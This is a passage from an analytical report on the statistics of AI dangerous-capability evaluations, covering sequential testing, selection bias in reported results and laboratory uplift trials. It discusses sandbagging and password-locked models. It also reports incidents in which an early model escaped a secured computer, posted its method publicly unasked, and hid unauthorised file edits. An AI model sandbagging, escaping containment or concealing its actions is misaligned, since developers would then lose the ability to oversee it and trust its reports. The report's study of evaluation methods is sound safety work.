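A sequential test can reduce this number by letting the evaluator stop early. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing software agents, uses the best-known version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator keeps a running likelihood ratio of the harmless rate (1%) to the dangerous one (10%), starting at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The evaluator stops and concludes that the capability is absent if the ratio reaches 19, or that it is present if the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep each error rate at about 5%.

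If a model fails every case, the test reaches its stopping threshold of 19 after 31 cases, about half of the planned 61. One success adds about 24 more. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes a little under 40 cases on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise report an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent. In dangerous capability evaluations, stopping early saves expert time only if specialists write the cases during testing. If they write all 61 in advance, it saves only the work of running and grading the rest.

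Evaluators can't get the same saving by recalculating an ordinary bound after each case and stopping when it is low enough. Suppose an evaluator checks at 29 cases, continues to 46 if the model has succeeded once, and continues to 61 if it has succeeded twice. Each check alone has an error rate below 5%, but a model with a true success rate of 10% would pass one of the three about 9% of the time.

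*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on a different risk, the probability that the next task will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid however often a tester checks it. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. On records of real coding sessions, the new bound was tighter than simpler ones based on the biologists' method. The basic version requires tasks drawn at random from actual use. An extension allows a different source of tasks, but a specialist's hand-picked set is not a random sample of attacks, however many cases the specialist adds.

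### When more cases don't help

All these calculations assume that a capable model would have shown its ability in some of the cases. If a broken tool or a refusal would have stopped it every time, q₁ is zero, and failing every case is no evidence that the model lacks the ability, however many cases are run.

Usually the evaluator only suspects such a problem. Let s be the probability that something would have hidden the capability throughout the test. A capable model then produces a clean result with a probability of at least s. An incapable model can't do so more than 100% of the time, so:

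Likelihood ratio ≥ s

If s is 20%, failing every case can cut the odds that the model is capable by a factor of five at most. An initial probability of 50% can fall only to about 17%, whether the model fails ten cases or ten thousand. Once a set has enough cases to detect an ability that isn't hidden, reducing s is more useful than adding cases.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers one worry, that outsiders will get more out of a model than the testers did. To assess this, the developer can compare the two groups' skills and resources. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. But the contractors can't match the whole research community, whose methods keep improving, so the developer has to repeat the tests as new methods appear. Retesting works only while the developer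 controls the model, because once it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model if a later test finds a dangerous capability.

The other worry is that the model itself performs below its ability. It may refuse dangerous tasks, or imitate how a human would attempt them when it could do better another way. It may also underperform on purpose to seem safe, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research thinks training a model to be helpful with all requests will probably remove general reluctance, since the reluctance would show up during that training. But a model that sandbags only on a few important tests could go through the training unchanged.

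To counter sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, testers can train it directly on dangerous tasks in a way that penalises poor performance. This is less reliable when there are few tasks. In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, which is to collude with other AI systems. It may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging on that task alone, in which case training on the first five might not have changed its behaviour. The training can also fail if it uses human examples that are worse than what the model could do by itself.

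Researchers can test their usual elicitation methods on a "password-locked" model, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They then check whether the methods recover the ability without the password. This is a positive control for underperformance, and it gives an estimate of q₁ when a model is hiding an ability. But a model that sandbags on its own initiative may do so differently from one that researchers trained to sandbag. Researchers also can't use this check for an ability they have never observed.

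Another way to detect deliberate underperformance is to look for scores below chance. Guessing gives about 10% on a multiple-choice test with ten options, and a model that knows the answers and avoids them would score lower. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in three small models told to underperform, using 500 questions in each of four subjects. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores need not fall below chance. The check doesn't help with a handful of hacking tasks, because a model without the skill would already score about zero.

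Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such problems that developers must prepare for more capability than their tests reveal, without knowing how much more. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests that developers rely on inability only when they can show a large margin of safety. If a model fails at the final step of a cyberattack, the margin is small, because a better tool might be all it needs. The margin is larger when a model fails much easier tasks despite having good tools and several attempts. Evaluators can test for a large margin by including cases well below the dangerous level, though a sandbagging model could fail those too.

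### Using what people already know

Winkler and colleagues object that the rule of three ignores everything people knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge in the prior. For the contrast agent, a uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the rule of three, but it assumes a 50% chance that the agent harms more than half of all patients, which nobody would believe. Other supposedly neutral priors give bounds between zero and 1.8%, so an analyst can't avoid the problem by picking a standard one.

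One proposal is to use the old agent's risk as a guide. Suppose doctors expect the new agent to have the same 0.15% risk as the old one, and are 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three would give a limit of 1.8%.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious figure can mislead. Smith, a co-author, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare genetic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 0.023%. Using that rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate, they calculated 5.3%, so the cautious figure made the disorder look about a third as likely. An evaluator who assumes a high rate of false passes could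 similarly dismiss a model's one genuine success.

These are good reasons to use prior knowledge, but prior knowledge can also decide the result in advance. The low bound for the contrast agent depends on assuming that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, when its safety is what the doctors wanted to find out. The risk is greater for AI models, which developers test partly because each may be much more capable than the last. Suppose an evaluator treats earlier models' failures as equivalent to one success in 100 cases. The 95% upper bound is then 3.0% before the new model is tested, and ten failures lower it to 2.7%. A report that gave only the second figure would suggest that the ten cases had shown the model to be safe, when nearly all of the reassurance came from earlier models.

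Some prior knowledge doesn't carry this risk. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that worked only with text. Anyone who knows how it was built can conclude, without running any cases, that it can't process audio. That conclusion rests on facts about the model itself, so it would hold whatever its predecessors could do. Few claims about current models are so easy to establish. A developer who argues that a model can't help with a cyberattack because the last one couldn't is relying on much weaker evidence.

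## Which cases get reported, and which are never seen?

Confidence intervals and upper bounds account for chance, but not for missing cases. If doctors publish only the cases of patients who recovered, a reader who does the statistics correctly will still overestimate how well the treatment works. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that people choose, keep or report some cases more readily than others. In medicine it mostly hides failures, but in AI evaluation it can hide failures or successes, depending on who is reporting and why.

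### The failures that doctors don't publish

Doctors seldom write up treatments that didn't work. Nissen and Wynn cite a study of *The Lancet* that found only 5% of case reports and 10% of case series described a treatment failure.

The shortage is even greater in dentistry. Oliveira and Leles (2006), in *Critical Appraisal and Positive Outcome Bias in Case Reports*, examined 435 reports of treatments, drawn at random from 28 Brazilian journals. In 431 of them (99.1%), the author described the treatment as a success. The other four weren't really reports of failure, since two patients had abandoned treatment and two reports didn't give the outcome. Some of the successes may not have lasted, but 36% of the reports included no follow-up. Most dental treatment works, so a high success rate isn't suspicious by itself, but it would be odd if no dentist in the sample had seen an instructive failure.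 Oliveira and Leles couldn't tell whether dentists were not submitting such reports or editors were rejecting them.

Larger studies go missing too. In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file-drawer problem", and *Publication bias*, a later review, says that about half of completed studies may remain unpublished. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* describes an analysis of 29,729 studies first reported as abstracts. Fewer than half were later published in full, and studies with positive results were more likely to be. Those missing studies can at least be traced through their abstracts, whereas a patient whose treatment failed in an ordinary clinic usually leaves no trace outside the medical records.

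Authors could help by saying how many patients they had treated, but few do. Richason, Paulson and colleagues (2009), in *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature*, found 85 reports of treatments in four journals over six years. Only two gave a denominator, the number of other patients who had received the same treatment, whether or not it worked. One report described a patient whose hiccups stopped after the Heimlich manoeuvre, which is meant for choking, but didn't include how many other people with hiccups had been treated this way. Hiccups usually stop by themselves. Only 27% of the 85 reports mentioned another possible explanation for the patient's recovery. Richason and colleagues point out that reporting only successes implies a success rate of 100%.

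### How selection changes a success rate

Suppose a treatment works for 20% of patients, and doctors publish every success but only a tenth of the failures. Of 1,000 patients, 200 recover and 800 don't, so 200 successes and 80 failures reach the journals. Readers see a success rate of 200/280, or 71%.

More generally, let p be the true success rate, and let r be the chance that a failure gets published divided by the chance that a success does. Then:

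Published success rate = p ÷ (p + r(1 − p))

| True success rate | Half of failures published | One in 10 published | One in 50 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 80% | 89% | 98% | 99.5% |

The table assumes doctors publish every success. A published rate of about 90% could come from a treatment that works 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and nobody can tell which without knowing r. If the treatments in *The Lancet*'s case reports really worked half the time, successes were 19 times as likely as failures to be published there.

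Collecting more published cases doesn't correct for selective reporting. The 95% Wilson interval for 200 successes in 280 cases is 66% to 76%, which looks precise but is far above the true rate of 20%.

Researchers can estimate r if they have a complete series to compare with the published reports. Bacteriophages are viruses that kill bacteria, and doctors sometimes use them on infections that antibiotics have not cured. *A Century of Clinical Use of Phages* found 95 case reports published since 1945, of which 87 (92%) were positive. Pirnay, Djebara and colleagues (2024) included all of the first 100 patients treated through a Belgian consortium in *Personalized bacteriophage therapy outcomes for 100 consecutive cases*, and found that 77.2% of their infections improved. If the two groups were comparable, failures were about a third as likely as successes to be published.

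That estimate is rough, because the case reports cover several decades and many describe more than one patient. The consecutive series also has no comparison group, so the 77.2% figure doesn't measure how much the phages helped. Randomised trials of phages have been disappointing so far. One common explanation is that the trials gave every patient the same product, while most of the successful cases used phages matched to the patient's bacteria. The series can't show whether that is the reason.

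### Small series in inherited bowel disease

In *A therapeutic atlas of monogenic inflammatory bowel disease*, Yeh, Charlesworth and colleagues (2026) looked for some of the treatment failures missing from published reports. They studied rare conditions in which a fault in a single gene inflames the gut, often from infancy. Each condition has too few patients for most randomised trials, so doctors depend on published cases.

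Yeh and colleagues collected 241 articles covering 35 treatments and 102 genetic causes. They scored each patient's response as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (full) and averaged the scores for each gene-drug combination. Of the 302 combinations with any results, 264 (87%) had fewer than five reported cases.

Treatment results tended to be good for genes with only small case series and more mixed for those with larger groups of patients. The difference was clearest for stem cell transplants and for anti-TNF drugs, which block a protein involved in inflammation. Chance should make some small series look unusually good and others unusually bad. If the bad ones are scarce, the most likely explanation is that nobody published them.

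To check, Yeh and colleagues asked children's gastroenterology centres in several countries about patients with faults in IL-10 signalling, which restrains inflammation. Anti-TNF drugs don't work well for these patients, so their doctors had probably tried something else. The survey found five patients who had taken ustekinumab or anakinra, two drugs that act on other parts of the immune system. All five had responded partially or not at all, which is why their doctors had not reported them.

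The five cases prove that unpublished failures exist, but not how many there are. The survey looked for poor results in a group where they were expected, so these cases have no denominator either. Yeh and colleagues add that the five cases don't show that the drugs are ineffective for this condition.

The review then kept only the combinations for which one could be confident that more than half of patients had responded at least partially, which left 19 of the 302. This filter removes results that could easily be luck, but it can't correct for selection, because it uses only published cases. If a drug's five published cases were all successes, five unpublished failures would cut its success rate from 100% to 50%.

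### Which AI results go missing

Striking successes make an AI model look more capable than it is. Anthropic gave an example in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model. During the first weeks of internal use, there were several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

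Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias here because it focused on positive claims. Nobody checked whether the model had made contributions that people had overlooked. The claims that seem most impressive at first are also the most likely to look weaker on inspection, just as extreme results from small trials are.

A collection of failures has the opposite effect. For the later system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gathered examples from its own work in which the model did worse than a skilled researcher, for instance by stating guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them. It used these examples, along with its wider experience of the model and other measurements, to argue that the model couldn't replace its research staff. A few clear failures can show that a model doesn't match researchers at everything, but not how often it falls short, because the collection leaves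 out the tasks it did well.

Evaluators may also keep a task because an earlier model failed it. This makes the next model look less capable than it is, but exaggerates the progress between the two. Suppose an evaluator has 50 easier tasks, each of which the old model has an 80% chance of solving, and 50 harder ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, the old model fails 10 of the easier tasks and 40 of the harder ones, and the evaluator keeps those 50. A new model with the same ability would solve about eight of the easier tasks and eight of the harder ones, scoring 32% instead of the 50% it would score on the full set. Because the old model failed every task that was kept, the new one would seem to have improved by 32 percentage points.

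Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser comes close to being an example of selection. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147 but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from the same task, with 50 categories of crashes as starting points, and Claude Mythos 5.1 later succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not choose crashes because the older model had failed on them, and selection couldn't explain such a large jump even if it had.

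The choice of cases affected the results. Nearly all of Claude Mythos Preview's successful attacks used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved. Anthropic's explanation, based on reading a few transcripts, is that Sonnet had identified the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once they were removed.

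When evaluators drop a test once models pass it, those successes go unreported, and a new model looks less capable than it would if all the results were included. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 leaves out CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about known software flaws, because Anthropic considered it saturated. The company also didn't run its automated tests of AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

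Anthropic says which tests it dropped, but these were the tests with the clearest scores. For AI research, the most important remaining evidence is the staff's experience working with the model. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was less confident in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company was "going on vibes".

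Retiring a test can also remove a poor result. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade the safety screening used by gene-synthesis companies. On this test, Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic says it is dropping the test because a good score may not mean the design would work in a laboratory.

Withholding hazardous results probably hides successes more often than failures, since a failed attempt is less useful to an attacker. Outsiders would then think a model safer than its developer does. Two examples from 2026 don't clearly fit this pattern. Anthropic removed many of its measures of how much AI was speeding up its research from a public report, calling them sensitive, which could mean commercially sensitive. METR used an undisclosed source when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 and said the source made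 it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, so the public may have seen less reassuring evidence than METR did.

### Incidents that nobody detects

An incident becomes public only if someone detects it and then discloses it. If monitoring catches half of all incidents and developers disclose a fifth of those, the public sees one in ten. The public record therefore understates how often incidents happen and over-represents the obvious ones.

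Some incidents are easy to detect. During one test, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The researcher found out it had succeeded when an unexpected email arrived. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

Other incidents involved concealment. In one, the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its changes out of the edit history. Anthropic says that early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it in less than 0.001% of interactions. That figure can include only the cases Anthropic found, and it is least likely to have found the ones that were hidden best.

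A rise in reported incidents may mean that models are behaving worse, or only that developers are looking harder for incidents. In August 2026, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but wanted the rating to reflect its greater uncertainty. That seems sensible when nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed.

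### Test cases taken from published reports

Some studies of AI diagnosis take their test cases from published case reports. These are convenient because they include a detailed history and a final diagnosis. But only some cases are written up and published, and this selection can make a model's score misleading.

Nissen and Wynn note that case reports often deal with the rare and atypical. A model that favours rare diseases will therefore do better on published cases than in a clinic. Suppose a set of symptoms is caused by a rare disease in one of every 1,000 ordinary patients who have them, but in half of the published cases, because few doctors write up the common cause. A model that always names the rare disease would be right 50% of the time on the published cases and 0.1% of the time in the clinic. Published cases can also understate the ability of a model that is good at recognising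 common illnesses, because those illnesses are underrepresented.

The cases have also been solved already. Patients whose doctors never found the cause are less likely to appear, and an author who knows the answer can choose which details to include, so the model gets an easier problem than the doctor had.

CoBench, an internal test at Anthropic, has a similar limitation. It gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The test leaves out problems the engineers couldn't solve, so the score probably overstates how well the model would handle everything that goes wrong. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored less, which is reasonable evidence that it couldn't replace them. A score above 85% would be weaker evidence that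 a model could, because the hardest problems are missing from the test.

The model may have been trained on published cases. If it has memorized the answers to 30% of the cases and can solve half of the rest, it will score 65% instead of 50%. Testers can avoid this by using only reports published after the model's training data ends. There should be enough of them, since Richason and colleagues put the number of new case reports at 40,000 a year even in 2009. But new reports still describe unusual cases that have already been solved, and later models may train on them.

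Hacking tests often use published cases too. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models get both the faulty version and the patch that fixed it. Success shows that a model can exploit a flaw, but not that it could have found the flaw itself.

### Remedies and their limits

Evaluators can prevent some selection bias by choosing their cases before they test the model. Medical researchers do this by preregistering a study, which means publishing a dated plan before they see the results. A plan for an AI evaluation would list the cases, the version of the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and any cutoff.

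Selective reporting matters most for clean results, in which the model fails every case. If an evaluator tries five sets of ten cases on a model with a 10% success rate, there is an 88% chance that the model will fail every case in at least one set. A report that mentions only that set would be very misleading.

Preregistration doesn't ensure that the chosen tasks match the real threat. Evaluators may also have good reasons to change their plans. For instance, some of Anthropic's biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the results. Changes like this are reasonable if the evaluator discloses them, as Anthropic did.

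Reporting every case attempted is useful even without a plan. Suppose a developer reports three successes in ten tasks and says that it left out the results of five others. A reader can work out that the full score was between 3 of 15 (20%) and 8 of 15 (53%). If the developer doesn't mention the other five, the reader has no reason to doubt the reported 30%. Even with a full list of results, outsiders have to trust that the developer left nothing out.

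In a consecutive series, doctors or developers can't choose which outcomes to include. Only 27 of the 100 patients in Pirnay and colleagues' study had appeared in earlier publications, so most of these cases might otherwise not have been published. But patients were still selected before treatment. The hospital that supplied the phages received 1,066 requests and treated 100 patients. Among 260 requests that it examined in detail, the most common reason for refusal was that it had no phages for the species of bacteria. The 77.2% improvement rate therefore applies to patients for whom a suitable phage was available, and Pirnay and colleagues don't generalise from it to other patients.

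Yeh and colleagues propose a shared register in which doctors would record patients, treatments and outcomes in a standard form as they go along. This would work best if doctors had to enter each patient before they knew the outcome. For claims of major research contributions, AI developers could similarly log every task of a certain type at the start and assess all of them later. Even a complete log of incidents would contain only those the developer had detected.

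Keeping test cases private protects them from leaking into training data, but models can still be trained on similar tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 did particularly well on a METR task based on a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and METR thought it plausible that developers had trained their models specifically for tasks of this kind.

But when evaluators keep cases secret, outsiders can't see how they chose them, and sending a private case to a developer's servers may still expose it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators held back private prompts from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days. This kept their tests private but left gaps in the model's record.

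An evaluator can make private cases partly checkable by publishing a digital fingerprint of the case file before testing. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so an auditor who later sees the cases can confirm they are the originals. The evaluator could still prepare several sets and show the auditor only the one with the most convenient result, unless the evaluator must also register the number of sets.

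## Do a few expert-crafted cases stand for the real danger?

A developer could register its cases in advance, report every result and still learn little about the danger, because the cases may not represent it. A model that answers questions about laboratory work may not help anyone do that work, and a person who can do it may still be far from able to carry out an attack. GRADE calls this problem indirectness.

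Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't make them more representative of the real danger. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 written questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 88% to 92%. That interval would be just as narrow if the model were no help at all in a laboratory.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have met this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour size for survival. Researchers use surrogates because they can measure them sooner and in fewer patients.

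The best-known failure involved heart attack survivors. Those with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. It included only people in whom the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

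The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them didn't prevent it, and the drugs also did harm in another way. Before trusting a surrogate, statisticians therefore want trials that show whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

Test scores for AI models can be misread in the same way. A virologist who can answer hard troubleshooting questions can usually do the bench work too, because both skills come from years in a laboratory. A model learned the answers without doing the bench work, so the same score may be much weaker evidence of what the model's user could do. Evaluators also can't check these surrogate measures against real attacks.

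### From a written answer to a completed threat

An evaluator who infers a threat from a test score assumes that the model's correct answers add up to a correct protocol, that someone can carry out the protocol, and that carrying it out successfully leads to a completed attack.

| Stage | How evaluators test it | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Question sets with known answers | Whether a user would know what to ask |
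| Correct protocol | Specialists grade written plans | Whether the plan would work |
| Practical success | Beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks | Getting materials and equipment, and joining the tasks together |
| Completed threat | No direct test | Everything except expert estimates |

Most expert-crafted cases in biology belong to the first two rows, but a few tests fall between rows. The blog post *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) describes one such test, in which the research organisation RAND looked at how AI agents get from a digital design to physical DNA.

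Hacking tasks usually test the danger more directly, because the test and the real attack both happen on computers. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has succeeded in practice, and the remaining doubt is mostly about how real networks differ from the test one.

### Do written tests predict laboratory success?

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025). They found that published question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had reached or passed expert level on nearly all of these sets. Some questions had little to do with the threat. In one set, the writers had inserted errors into public protocols for the model to find, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

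Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. The companies had hardly tested hand skills and access to a laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics emphasise. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger.

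The laboratory trial that CSIS cites ran that summer and tested the next stage. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

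The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI either greatly reducing success or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

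The partial results favoured AI. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A hierarchical model combining all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. With only five tasks, that range depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

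In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks, using models from the same period. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

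The two studies differed in participants and measures as well as setting, so the gap between 4.16 and 0.79 does not isolate the effect of moving from written tasks to laboratory work. The results do show that a large gain on written tasks can occur without a detectable gain in finished laboratory work.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is too small to settle the matter. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.52). The researchers' observations were more useful than these counts. While they were designing the pilot, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech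 kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, a problem that a written test would be unlikely to reveal.

### Why the laboratory gains were small

One explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing something and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups of the 153-person trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

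Another possible explanation is that the novices used the models badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with university-level knowledge of biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The models were also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's transcripts and notebooks to study the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied list before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 29 of them used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Many had requested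 several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the bench was 12 of 29, or 41%, rather than the 12 of 56, or 21%, that had made hand skills look like the main obstacle.

The 29 may have been better at laboratory work than the rest, so 41% could be too high for beginners in general. Still, much of the failure came from a step that people can do entirely on a computer. A written test of that step would have predicted this part of the failure, which the published question sets evidently did not. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial's result therefore applies to the models of mid-2025, and a repeat with newer models could find a larger benefit.

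### A sample or a bottleneck?

One way to justify relying on a short list of cases is to present it as a sample of a domain, so that the score estimates how well the model would do on the rest of the domain. This requires a description of the domain and a fair way of choosing cases from it, which specialists rarely have. An average can also mislead when an attacker has to complete every step. A model that gives adequate help on eight of ten steps may seem dangerous, but if it is useless on the other two, the attacker may be stuck.

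Alternatively, the evaluator can argue that each case tests a bottleneck, a step that blocks the whole path to harm if the model fails it. The number of cases then matters much less, because failing one well-chosen case could rule out a threat.

In 1975, the political scientist Harry Eckstein made a related argument, that a single "crucial case" can test a theory if its result would be hard to explain away. In a least likely case, conditions are so unfavourable to the theory that its success there suggests it will hold elsewhere. Eckstein's example was Robert Michels' study of European socialist parties. Michels believed that small elites come to control all large organisations, and he found that they controlled even parties devoted to equality. In a most likely case, conditions favour the theory, so its failure there counts heavily against it.

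For a dangerous capability, a least likely case is a very hard task that a model passes, and a most likely case is an easy one that it fails despite good tools. Drawing conclusions from either requires knowing which tasks are hard for the model, and these may not be the tasks that are hard for people. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Anyone who treated the original test as a most likely case would have underestimated the model.

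A bottleneck argument has a further weakness, which is that the attacker may get past the step without the model's help. Suppose a path has four steps, and an unaided beginner's chances of completing them, given success so far, are 50%, 10%, 50% and 20%. The chance of completing the path is the product:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%

Now suppose a model gives no help with the 10% step but raises each of the others to 90%:

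0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.3%

The model fails the bottleneck case completely, yet it makes overall success nearly 15 times as likely. The overall chance of success can't exceed the chance of passing the bottleneck, which is 10% here, so the argument works only if people without AI have almost no chance of passing it. In the 2025 trial, five beginners completed all three core tasks with only the internet. This shows that those tasks are hard for beginners, but not that beginners can't get past them.

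The argument also fails if an attacker can take another route. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, failure at an advanced technique is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker could avoid the technique. An attacker might also recruit someone who already has the missing skill. To rely on a bottleneck, evaluators need evidence that every realistic path goes through it, and a list of cases can't provide that.

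Experts can also misjudge which step is the bottleneck. The trial's designers expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI succeeded. The DNA task was much harder than they expected, partly because of the pieces chosen for it. An evaluator who had picked growing cells as the crucial case would have tested a step that most beginners could do with a search engine.

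### How far experts agree

If experts disagree about the right answer to a case or the quality of a plan, the result depends on who wrote the case or graded the plan. On GPQA, a 2023 set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, other specialists in the same field chose the writer's answer about 65% of the time.

Agreement looks far worse on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The format explains some of this, because each question has between four and ten statements and the expert must identify all the true ones. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 22%. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the shortfall comes from mistakes and how much from real disputes between specialists.

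Plans have no answer key, so graders have to estimate whether they would work. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), technical specialists judged the science and operational specialists judged matters such as the chance of being caught. Both panels also estimated each plan's overall chance of success, without knowing whether its author had used AI. Evaluators who do this should publish both panels' estimates, since a large gap would show that the result depends on the choice of grader. Even if the panels agreed, their score would still be a substitute for a real test, because nobody carries out the plan.

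Experts can also be wrong when they agree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected 8% and 16%, and biosecurity experts were in between. All three groups guessed too high for both arms of the trial. The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them, and they mostly misjudged what beginners can do unaided. This is worrying because virologists write many of the test cases and decide which steps are hard.

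The same people disagreed widely about the final stage, from laboratory skill to disaster. The middle half of their estimates of the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The spread narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI raised completion of the core tasks from 5% to 25%. They evidently thought laboratory success was relevant to the threat, but that a fivefold increase in success would only about double the risk of an outbreak.

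### Starting from the threshold

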